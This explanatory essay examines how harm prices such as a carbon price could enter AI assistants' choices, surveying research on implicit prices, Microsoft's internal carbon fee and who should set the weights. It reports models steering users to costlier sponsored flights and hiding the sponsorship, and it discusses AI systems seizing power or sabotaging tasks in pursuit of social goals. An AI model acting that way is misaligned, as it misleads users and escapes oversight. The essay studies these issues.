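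Agents might agree on a common limit themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in a version of GovSim write catch limits and penalties as code, vote on them and then live under them. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to survive. When the lake could support everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

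When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, making rules barely helped, and only 2.5% of groups succeeded. Starting groups with a common fund of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly because they could vote to support members who ran short. People may also accept a tight limit more readily if those who give something up get something in return.

Tradable limits offer another way to compensate those who hold back. Suppose two providers have separate budgets, and the shadow price is 10 dollars for the first and 3 dollars for the second. If the second provider sells one unit of its budget to the first for 6 dollars, total harm stays the same and both gain. Trading continues until the two shadow prices are equal.

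*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes tradable limits on the computing that AI companies' systems use to answer users. The limits don't cover the harm that assistants cause when they act for someone. Each company would get free allowances each year and could sell or save any it didn't need. Bornstein and Bedi chose free allocation partly because companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid paying, a problem they call "AI leakage".

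In their model, a company chooses its amount of computing *x* to minimise

$$x^{-k} + a\,x$$

where the first term is the loss from weaker performance, *k* sets how quickly that loss falls with more computing, and *a* is the cost of a unit. The best choice is (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)). If allowances trade at a price *b* per unit of computing, the cost of a unit rises to *a* + *b*, and the multiplier on the company's limit equals *b*. With *k* at 1 and both *a* and *b* at 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1.

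The number of free allowances doesn't affect this choice, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. But the allowance price is an input to the model, which doesn't calculate the price that would keep all companies' combined use within a set total. The proposal also gives companies allowances in proportion to the computing they already do, so the total could grow as they expand. To limit harm with tradable budgets, a regulator or a group of providers would have to fix the total first and then divide it.

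## The prices language models already place on harm

An assistant's choices between cheap, dirty flights and cleaner, more expensive ones can reveal an implicit price on pollution, even if its provider never sets an internal price. Economists have long estimated such prices from people's choices, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

### Recovering a price from choices

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant to choose between hundreds of pairs of flights that differ in fare and CO2. The auditor then fits a logit model, in which the probability of choosing flight A is

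$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = c - \beta_m\,(m_A - m_B) - \beta_h\,(h_A - h_B)$$

Here *m* is the fare in euros, *h* is the CO2 in kilograms, and *c* measures any tendency to pick the flight listed first. The coefficients *β_m* and *β_h* measure how strongly each euro and each kilogram counts against a flight, so the implicit price of CO2 is *β_h*/*β_m* euros per kilogram.

If *β_h* is 0.004 per kilogram and *β_m* is 0.02 per euro, the implicit price is 0.20 euros per kilogram, or 200 euros per tonne. An assistant with these coefficients and no bias toward the first flight listed has an even chance of paying 20 euros more to avoid 100 kg of emissions.

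Dividing the coefficients removes the effect of how consistently the assistant chooses. A more consistent assistant might have coefficients of 0.008 and 0.04, but its price would still be 200 euros a tonne. But the auditor has to vary fares and emissions independently. If every cleaner flight cost 20 cents more for each kilogram it saved, no statistical method could separate the two effects.

The logit model suits language models well because, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a language model scores each possible next word or word fragment, then picks one at random with logit probabilities. If it can answer only "A" or "B", the scores of those two answers work as utilities. Researchers can read these scores directly in models whose weights are public and estimate them from repeated choices in other models.

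*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) applied this method to 28 models, which chose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Five models picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, so the method couldn't measure a price for them. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value of one extra point in a hotel's review score ranged from $68 to $1,071 at a $250 room rate. It was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano, so a provider can't assume that a smaller version of its model makes the same trade-offs.

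Some models may not have a single price for a given harm. Of the 21 models whose choices clearly favoured lower room rates, ten were better described by dollar differences in price, ten by percentage differences, and one equally well by both. If a model responds to percentages and prices carbon at 200 euros a tonne on a 300-euro flight, it would price carbon at 400 euros a tonne on a 600-euro flight. *PriceBench* shows how to test for such prices, but none of its hotel attributes measured harm to other people, so it doesn't show how much a model would spend to avoid a tonne of carbon.

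### Asking models for the price of a tonne

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Greener Than Humans?*, asking 31 models how much a tonne of CO2 should cost and how much it costs society. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, below the 300 euros published by the German Environment Agency, where some of the researchers work. The agency's figure gives extra weight to losses in poorer countries, while the models' answers may reflect unweighted estimates.

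Eleven models gave answers of up to 100 euros per tonne, near the EU permit price of about 73. They may have reproduced the market price, which measures the cost of meeting the emissions cap rather than the damage a tonne of emissions causes.

Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the answers, because the models may have misunderstood the questions or handled large numbers badly. The same model's answers about how much it would invest to preserve ecosystems could differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question mentioned billions or trillions. For nitrogen pollution, answers ranged from a few euros to thousands, while the agency's figure is about 107,000. An assistant that acted on such answers would price carbon fairly sensibly and nitrogen hardly at all. Europe's car taxes came to favour diesel because they did the same.

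The researchers also tested whether three of the models changed their environmental attitudes when given a role ("You are the CFO of a large corporation") or told that the user had that role ("I am the CFO"). They scored each model from 0 to 10 on concern about the environment and on beliefs about it, then measured how far, on average, six roles moved the pair of scores.

| Model | Average shift when the model has the role | Average shift when the user has the role |
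|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

All three models scored higher when the user worked for an environmental charity, and they tended to score lower when the user was an economically liberal politician. If a price shifted in the same way, a tonne of emissions would count for less when a sceptic booked the flight, although it would do the same damage. But this test covered only attitudes, and across the 31 models the price answers were only weakly related to the other measures, so the shifts in attitude are weak evidence of how a user's identity would affect the price.

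All of these are stated values. A model that names 150 euros a tonne gives up nothing to avoid that tonne, and *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 paper on eliciting preferences, notes that stated preferences often differ from behaviour in both people and language models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When an assistant books a real flight, the user still bears the cost, so the assistant lacks the stake that makes a person's purchases informative. A booking is still better evidence than a survey answer, because the provider needs to predict bookings.

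### Exchange rates between lives

The best-known attempt to find hidden trade-offs in language models concerns human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries. They fitted a utility to each outcome, then a curve for each kind of good:

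$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

where *N* is the number of units of good *X*. Setting two curves equal gives the exchange rate between the goods. If *a* is 1 for both and the values of *b* differ by 2.3, ten units of one good are worth one unit of the other.

By this method, GPT-4o, now an old model, valued about ten American lives the same as one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might answer that it doesn't favour one country's people over another's. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences, since the models' responses only indicated which outcome they preferred.

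A logarithmic curve would make a poor penalty term even if its exchange rates were fair, because it gives the same value to every doubling. If an assistant valued avoided CO2 this way, going from 100 to 200 kg avoided would count as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 kg, so each kilogram would be worth ten times as much in the first case. But the damage from a tonne of CO2 hardly depends on how many other tonnes one user avoids.

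Later studies have tested how much similar choices depend on wording and order, although they did not retest these exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. That removes a mild preference for the first option, but it can hide a strong one. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines this problem. It also found that translating 18 dilemmas into English changed eight models' choice probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average and reversed two to six choices.

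Buchanan and Foster measured the effect of order by offering 12 models two identical investments. Nine put an average of more than 95% of the probability on one label. Yet all 12 reliably preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and they rarely contradicted themselves across pairs. Adding a third option worse than both others changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two, which shouldn't happen under the logit model.

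An option's position in the list therefore matters most when two options are nearly tied, which is also when a small change in the carbon price would alter the choice. For many close decisions, the order of flights on a website could matter more than whether the assistant uses a carbon price of 150 or 250 euros a tonne.

Wording can change the money values models give too. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models how much compensation a user should accept for waiting an extra hour. For most models, the amount changed when the wait was for a medical appointment or when the prompt mentioned the user's gender. But *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) rewrote its prompts in five ways and found that models' decisions in realistic scenarios stayed highly stable. Their descriptions of their own values changed moderately. This suggests that auditors should test choices in realistic settings, though it doesn't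 show that those choices would imply a stable price.

### Surveyed values and behaviour in three dilemmas

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared surveys with behaviour in games. They tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) with 15 survey instruments, which offered simple one-off choices. In some of these, models could spend tokens on retiring EU emissions permits. The same models then played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew:

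- In the public goods game, a contribution cost the player money but raised the two players' combined earnings.
- In the collective-risk game, both players could lose money if they contributed too little between them.
- In the common-pool game, both drew on a shared stock that could collapse.

Each game also had an environmental outcome, which the researchers reported separately and never added to anyone's earnings. They assumed that a model valued the results according to

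$$U \propto w_E\,E + w_M\big[X + a\,(Y - X)\big] - w_Q\,|Y - X|$$

where *X* is the model's own earnings, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is the environmental outcome. The weights *w_E*, *w_M* and *w_Q* cover the environment, money and equality, and *a* is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. For a model that cares only about its own money and the environment, the implicit price of one unit of environmental harm is *w_E*/*w_M* tokens. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, that is a quarter of a token.

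A model that takes too much from a shared stock, like the agents that drained the energy reserve, might give the environment little weight or might plan badly. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the weights together with short-sightedness, random errors and a tendency to repeat earlier moves.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave the environment a high weight in the surveys and valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own. In the games, they gave their partner's earnings almost no weight. The weight they gave the environment also fell in every game, to near zero for all three models in the common-pool game and for two of them in the public goods game. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap between surveys and games, because in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models still earned more for themselves than the surveys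 predicted.

The researchers also gave the models 24 personas with different priorities. The personas had a clear effect, but its size depended on the setting. This table shows the average weight for a persona told to care only about the environment. A model that followed that instruction exactly would score 1.

| Setting | Estimated environmental weight |
|---|---|
| Surveys | 0.945 |
| Collective-risk game | 0.985 |
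| Public goods game | 0.879 |
| Common-pool game | 0.423 |

Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. Estimates from one game generally predicted choices in the others at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its persona perfectly. A provider that wants to know how its assistant treats a shared resource should therefore watch it use one, even in a simple simulation, before relying on a questionnaire. The study used only one wording for each game and persona. Its environmental units also don't correspond to tonnes, so it can't give a price in euros.

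### How the user's profile changes the rate

An implicit price depends on how much the assistant cares about both its user's money and the harm. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms to choose between and varied the information about the user. The table shows how much the models would pay per night, in Hong Kong dollars, for access to the hotel's club.

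| Information about the user | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Student travelling on a budget | −190 | 160 | Always chose the cheapest room |
| Business traveller whose company pays | 9,746 | 12,730 | 92,562 |

In an earlier survey of hotel guests, leisure travellers valued club access at 411 Hong Kong dollars and business travellers at 513, a difference of only 25%. The value Gemini placed on club access was more than a hundred times higher for the business traveller, probably because the prompt made price almost irrelevant. The value is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, so a coefficient near zero makes it enormous.

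A carbon price could behave the same way. In the flight example, if *β_m* falls from 0.02 to 0.002 when the assistant learns that a company is paying, and *β_h* stays the same, the implicit price rises from 200 to 2,000 euros a tonne. If the assistant always picks the cheapest option for the student, it gives no weight to anything else, including harm to strangers. There are reasons to charge poorer users less per tonne, but they don't justify a price of zero for a student and a tenfold increase for anyone whose company is paying.

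A user's past choices had similar effects. Showing the models three earlier choices of the more expensive room multiplied the value they placed on club access by 6 to 10. When the researchers also gave the models the business profile, Gemini's choices seemed to favor higher prices, so an implicit price is meaningless in that case.

The length of a description also mattered. Reusens and colleagues described club access in more detail than the other features, and when they removed the detail, the value Llama placed on it fell from 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. By analogy, an airline might win more bookings with a paragraph about its sustainable fuel than with a flight that emits less.

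### When agents make the booking

In *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) tested models on searching and booking rather than on choosing "A" or "B" in a prompt. They gave ten models booking tools and requests that never mentioned animal welfare. In each of 13 scenarios, the option that best matched the request involved harm to animals, such as a bullfight in Seville or an elephant ride in Thailand. Picking at random would have avoided the harm 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 18% and 47%. But the models could identify the welfare concerns about bullfighting when asked directly.

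The harmful option was also the best match for the user's request, so the agent may have chosen it only because it put that request first. These choices suggest that whatever weight the models gave the animals was usually too small to outweigh a better match, but they don't show that the models gave the animals no weight.

The models avoided harm more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points and 48 on average, when the prompt included one sentence saying that the agent worked for a travel company that cared about the people, animals and places affected by a trip. A provider can therefore raise the weight on harm with an instruction. But the same instruction affects different models very differently, so the provider can't know what weight it has set until it measures the result.

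The content of web pages also influences an assistant's choices. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models shopped in a simulated online store. The trials varied prices, ratings, the order of products and labels such as "best seller". Each of these changed people's choices by about 4 to 10 percentage points, but some changed agents' choices by more than 90. In the flight example, a label that raised the chance of choosing a flight from 50% to 80% would outweigh nearly 350 kg of CO2, so a seller could cancel out the assistant's carbon price by adding a few words to a page.

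No 2026 test appears to have made agents with booking tools trade a user's money against emissions. The closest is a task in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025), in which six models, all now old, and 100 Americans chose between flights with different prices and emissions. In all 30 of the study's everyday tasks, including this one, at least some models chose significantly differently from people. But one set of flights can only show whether the price a model places on emissions is above or below certain values. If an agent pays 30 euros more to avoid 100 kg of emissions, its price is at least 300 euros a tonne, but it could be 3,000.

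*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) found that web agents given explicit values compared more products and discussed trade-offs between price and environmental responsibility. But sometimes an agent mentioned its values and then clicked on a discount anyway. An auditor should therefore score the agent's purchases rather than its explanations.

### What an audit would need

Under fixed conditions, researchers can already measure the price a capable model places on a harm. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that price to stay the same when the user, the page or the task changes. Nobody seems to have measured a carbon price in an agentic task, so it is unknown whether a model would still apply one there.

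An audit could start with the flight example. If fares typically differ by about 50 euros and emissions by about 250 kg, a thousand independent choices would be enough to estimate a price of 200 euros a tonne to within about 40 euros, with 95% confidence. The auditor should show every pair in both orders and report how often the model picks the first option before calculating anything. Kireyev excluded models that picked the first option more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. If a higher fare doesn't make the model less likely to choose a flight, the auditor should report that the model has no usable price.

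The auditor would then repeat the test with different wordings, languages, user profiles and numbers of options. The provider should say beforehand which of these may change the price. It might allow a lower price in a poorer country, for example, but not for a user who says she is an economic liberal.

Next, the agent should make the same choices on realistic booking pages, some with "best seller" labels. Some pages should show the emissions, and on others the agent should have to look them up. If an assistant prices a tonne of emissions at 200 euros when the page shows them but never looks them up otherwise, its effective price is zero on every site that leaves them out. The audit should also cover other harms, such as NOx and noise, and the provider should repeat it for each new model.

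If the measured price is wrong, retraining might correct it. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely. Nobody has shown that the same method works for carbon or that the result would hold on a cluttered web page. For choices with known fares and emissions, it seems safer to let the language model collect the options and have ordinary software subtract the penalty and rank them. The provider then knows the price because it set the penalty itself, and the audit only has to check that the agent found the right options and booked the top-ranked one.

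## Microsoft's internal carbon fee and the question of who sets the price

Even if ordinary software subtracts the penalty, somebody still has to choose how large it is. Since 2012, Microsoft has set its own carbon price and charged its divisions for the carbon they emit. The fee doesn't affect how the company's AI models behave, so it is evidence about assistants only by analogy.

### Who set the fee and what it covered

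The fee's chief architect was TJ DiCaprio, a senior director at Microsoft. DiCaprio told Trellis, a sustainability news site, that the fee gave business groups an incentive to meet the company's goal of carbon neutrality. It first applied to data centres, software labs, offices and air travel, according to BusinessGreen's *Microsoft's TJ DiCaprio reveals how the company is imposing an internal carbon fee*.

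In 2019 Microsoft nearly doubled its internal carbon fee to 15 dollars a tonne, Trellis reported, so the earlier rate must have been about 8 dollars. In January 2021 Microsoft extended the fee, at a lower starting rate, to the rest of Scope 3, which covers indirect emissions such as those from suppliers and customers' use of its products. Microsoft (2022) then announced a fee of 100 dollars a tonne for business travel and promised further increases through fiscal 2030. Company reports from 2024 and 2025 show 100 dollars for travel and 15 for everything else, according to Trellis' *Microsoft, Autodesk and SwissRe among companies with highest internal carbon fees*.

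Microsoft based its 2022 fee increase on the cost of cutting emissions, not on the marginal damage they cause, and wanted the travel fee to help pay for cleaner aviation fuel. The $15 rate is less than a tenth of the EPA's $190 estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

### What happened to Microsoft's emissions

Microsoft spent the fee revenue on carbon offsets, energy efficiency and renewable power. After three years it reported energy savings of $10 million a year, 10.2 billion kWh of renewable power and a cut of about 7.5 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, according to Trellis. If each kilowatt-hour of renewable power avoided half a kilogram of CO2, the power alone would account for about 5 million of those tonnes. Much of the early effect therefore probably came from spending the money rather than from managers responding to the price.

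Emissions have grown a great deal since then, as Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) shows.

| | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions (million tonnes) | 13.1 | 21.1 | +62% |
| Capital goods, such as buildings and servers (million tonnes) | 3.4 | 9.0 | +163% |
| Business travel (million tonnes) | 0.33 | 0.24 | −27% |
| Revenue (billion dollars) | 143 | 282 | +97% |

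Some of the increase occurred because Microsoft stopped buying short-term renewable energy certificates in February 2025. This helps explain why its reported emissions from purchased electricity rose from 0.3 to 2.7 million tonnes in a year. But the company also used more than three times as much electricity in fiscal 2025 as in 2020.

Nobody knows how much Microsoft would have emitted without the fee, so these figures don't show that it failed. Travel has the highest fee and its emissions fell, but people also learned to meet by video during the pandemic. The figures do show that the charge is small. At the current rates, a fee on every tonne in fiscal 2025 would come to about 337 million dollars, or 0.12% of revenue. That is unlikely to stop Microsoft building a data centre it expects to be profitable. At 190 dollars a tonne, the bill would be about 4 billion dollars.

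### Fees that companies pay and prices they use only on paper

Microsoft stresses that its divisions really pay the fee. Many other companies use what they call a shadow price, which they add to a project's cost when deciding whether to approve it but never charge to anyone. In its stricter sense, a shadow price is the value of relaxing a limit by one unit.

Suppose a factory can buy a gas boiler, or a heat pump that costs 50,000 dollars more over its life and avoids 1,000 tonnes of CO2. At 60 dollars a tonne, a fee and a shadow price both favour the heat pump by 10,000 dollars. If the heat pump costs 80,000 dollars more, the factory buys the boiler under both, but only the fee makes it also pay 60,000 dollars into a fund that can cut emissions elsewhere.

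A penalty term in an assistant's objective function resembles the shadow price, because it affects choices but collects no money. Therefore only the fee's effect on managers' choices carries over to an assistant, not the results of Microsoft's fund, and that effect is probably weak at 15 dollars a tonne.

Fewer than 600 companies reported charging an internal carbon fee in 2024 to CDP, a nonprofit that collects companies' environmental data. Trellis also describes a survey by the research firm Carbon Capital Lab of more than 220 companies with internal carbon prices.

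| Company | Highest fee (dollars a tonne) | What it covers | Fee on other emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re | 134 | Own fuel, purchased energy and business travel | |
| Microsoft | 100 | Business travel | 15 |
| Etsy | 100 | Own fuel, purchased energy and business travel | 15 |
| Autodesk | 33 | All emissions | |

Companies that earn more profit per tonne tend to set higher fees, according to Margaret Morales, who founded the firm. The fees therefore seem to depend partly on what a company can afford, so an AI provider that copied them would be basing its price partly on other companies' budgets.

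### Users who never agreed to the charge

When an employee's flight emits a tonne of carbon dioxide, Microsoft moves 100 dollars from a division's budget to a fund that the company also controls. An assistant that put the same price on emissions could choose a train for a user to avoid a tonne of emissions, even if the train were worth 99 dollars less to her than the flight. She would bear that loss, and no fund would gain from it.

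The divisions also have some say, because Microsoft's Climate Council includes senior leaders from every business group. The people who pay the fee can therefore argue with the people who set the policy, while an assistant's users have no similar representation.

The analogy works much better when a company deploys an assistant to book its own staff's travel. If the company sets the price at 100 dollars a tonne, it pays the higher fares itself. But its employees still bear some of the burden, because one who takes the slower train may lose a Sunday evening that isn't counted in any budget.

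### What the developers' rules require

None of the published rules that researchers and journalists have described in detail quantifies harm to third parties. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares two of the main documents in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*.

Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to act in the most beneficial way when a client's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. This comparison suits severe harms better than diffuse ones, because a safety code forbids some actions and permits the rest without penalty. It gives no guidance on a shortcut that slightly delays thousands of strangers.

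OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior, is more restrictive. A model must not take actions directly aimed at benefiting humanity unless someone instructs it to. But when an instruction is ambiguous, the model should assume that the user has a weak preference for human flourishing, unless evidence suggests otherwise. This assumption is like a small internal price that the model attributes to the user, who can set it to zero. It might break a tie between two similar flights, but it couldn't justify a much worse result for the user.

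Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that the draft ranks the code first, the policies of the business deploying the model second and the user's preferences third. The clauses Hennis describes deal with shutdown, audit records and permissions, and none of them prices harm to third parties. Microsoft wasn't yet training its models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

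The ranking would matter if Microsoft later added a carbon price to the code, because neither a business nor a user could overrule it. A model must also fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code. That rule makes sense for a ban on resisting shutdown, but a price is meant to let a large enough benefit outweigh the harm. A provider that puts a price in such a code should therefore make clear that exceeding some level of emissions isn't a violation.

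### When the objective includes the company's own profit

Whoever controls an assistant's objective can add other terms to it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what happens when one of those terms is a commission. They had 23 models act as a booking assistant with a choice between two flights. One flight cost nearly twice as much but came from an airline that paid the company. The instructions suggested favouring sponsors but didn't require it.

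Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have since replaced these. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

Wu and colleagues described the assistant's objective as

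$$U_{\text{agent}} = \beta\, U_{\text{user}} + \gamma\, U_{\text{company}}$$

The user's term divides the fare by her wealth, much like an equity weight with *η* equal to 1. The company's term includes a commission of 1%, 10% or 20% of the fare. The models responded fairly consistently to the user's wealth but less consistently to the size of the commission, and they tended to favour the sponsor whatever it paid.

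A provider could use a carbon price to hide this kind of term. For example, a sponsored flight might cost 20 dollars more than its rival, emit 50 kg less CO2 and pay a 15-dollar commission.

| Advantage of the sponsored flight | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Fare | −20.00 |
| CO2 at 190 dollars a tonne | +9.50 |
| Score without the commission | −10.50 |
| Commission, counted in full | +15.00 |
| Score with the commission | +4.50 |

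The assistant books the flight because of the commission, but it could truthfully tell the user that the flight emits less. An auditor who saw only the choice would infer a carbon price of at least 400 dollars a tonne and might praise the provider for it. To find the real reason, the auditor would have to offer the assistant the same two flights without the commission.

Assistants don't reliably disclose sponsorship either. When the models brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Telling the models to put the customer first worked for many of them, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

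Users can protect themselves from sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In a replication, *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that this cut the rate of such recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models, and from 53% to zero across two from OpenAI. The same request might also remove the effect of a carbon penalty that a provider had put in a prompt, since a user who asks for a table of fares and times may never see the emissions.

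### Forethought's case for prosocial AI

Forethought argues that AI systems should sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even when this is slightly worse for the user. One of its examples is a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it delays his delivery. As AI systems make more of society's decisions, small tendencies like this could add up to large benefits. A penalty for diffuse harm is a more modest version, since it only changes how the assistant does what the user asked.

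Forethought responds to the worry about company power by arguing that developers should publish these tendencies and limit them to uncontroversial ones. It suggests asking what all users would want from the models in every situation, including when somebody else is using them. This test works well for traffic. In the tunnel example, pricing delay shortened the average trip, so drivers who didn't know which road they would get would all prefer it. The test works much less well for carbon, because many of the victims aren't users and some haven't been born.

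One reader replied that no social drive is uncontroversial, because every such drive is an ethical constraint and people dispute all ethical constraints. This seems too strong for traffic, where hardly anyone thinks a stranger's minute is worth nothing. The objection is stronger against a carbon price, since the US government has told its own agencies to avoid using one. OpenAI's rules reflect a related concern, that an assistant shouldn't have an agenda of its own.

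Forethought also takes seriously the risk that an AI system with goals for society would seize power to achieve them. It therefore prefers rules and narrow habits to goals that the system optimises, and suggests that people and separate AI systems work out beforehand which habits would do the most good. A general instruction to minimise harm to the world would go against this advice. A fixed price, applied by ordinary software to a list of ten flights, mostly avoids the problem because the assistant has no reason to do anything except rank the list.

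Forethought also worries that good intentions could serve as an excuse. If an assistant sabotages a task, its developers may not be able to tell whether it was pursuing power or trying to help society. A published carbon price makes bookings easier to check. If the assistant rejects a flight that would have ranked first at 190 dollars a tonne, the price can't explain the choice, and somebody should investigate.

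### Candidates for setting the weights

The provider has the strongest practical claim to setting the price. It can measure harm across millions of users, as Google did in its ten-city experiment, and apply one method everywhere. Google held no public vote on how much slower anyone's route could be in that experiment. The main objections are that the provider has a conflict of interest, as with the sponsored flights, and that one company would settle trade-offs for so many strangers. Publishing the formula makes abuse easier to catch, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in the formula.

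A business that deploys the assistant knows its customers better than the provider does and can tell them about the price before they sign up. It can also add one sentence to the prompt to make a model give more weight to harm, as in the travel-agent test. But the business may earn commissions, and a travel site that set a high carbon price could lose customers to one that set none. It seems reasonable to let businesses raise the provider's price, especially for their own staff, but not to let them lower it without telling users.

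If users made the choice, as they do with Google Maps' fuel-efficient routes, nobody would lose time or money without agreeing to it. But users would be setting the price of harm to other people, and they would lose nothing by setting it at zero. An opt-out is still worth having, because it limits the provider's power and because users who dislike the penalty can change assistants anyway. The provider could also publish how many people opt out, which would show whether the default has much support.

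A legislature or regulator has the best claim to speak for the public, and it can bind every provider, so a careful provider wouldn't lose users to its rivals. A 1993 Minnesota law requires the state's utility regulator to set a range of environmental costs, which power companies must use when they plan new plants. The law is a precedent for a public body setting a shadow price that private companies apply.

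But official values can change after an election, and a legislature has no mandate from victims abroad. A legislature could also tax the harm, which would raise revenue and reach people who don't use an assistant. Setting a weight inside assistants makes more sense for harms that are hard to tax, such as a few seconds of delay on an ordinary street.

On a citizens' panel, people who earn no commission could have time to study the question. AI companies have tried similar exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the result. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, and revised parts of the Model Spec. The exercises produced principles and rankings rather than prices, and the companies decided how to use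 them.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members were chosen by lot, considered a problem closer to that of the holiday flight. In 2020 it proposed ending domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours. Parliament cut the limit to two and a half hours, so people in power may weaken a panel's advice. A panel also has no special skill at estimating damage, so it would be more useful for the moral choices behind a price, such as how much to discount future harm or how much weight to give losses in poorer countries. Economists could then calculate the price from its answers.

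The people harmed know things that nobody else does, and they can sometimes act without the provider's consent, as Leonia did when it closed its side streets. But they have a reason to overstate their losses if those statements set the price and they pay nothing for the result. When each person loses less than a second, few would bother to report it. People not yet born can't report their losses. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016 to speak for them, but the commissioner advises public bodies and can't set prices for those bodies.

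These candidates could share the job. A regulator could set a range for the carbon price, with a panel advising on the discount rate and on losses in poorer countries. The provider could publish a figure within that range, and the user could switch the price off. Victims could report harms the provider missed and challenge its estimates. An independent auditor would still have to check for commissions, because even a price everyone approved could be used to hide one.
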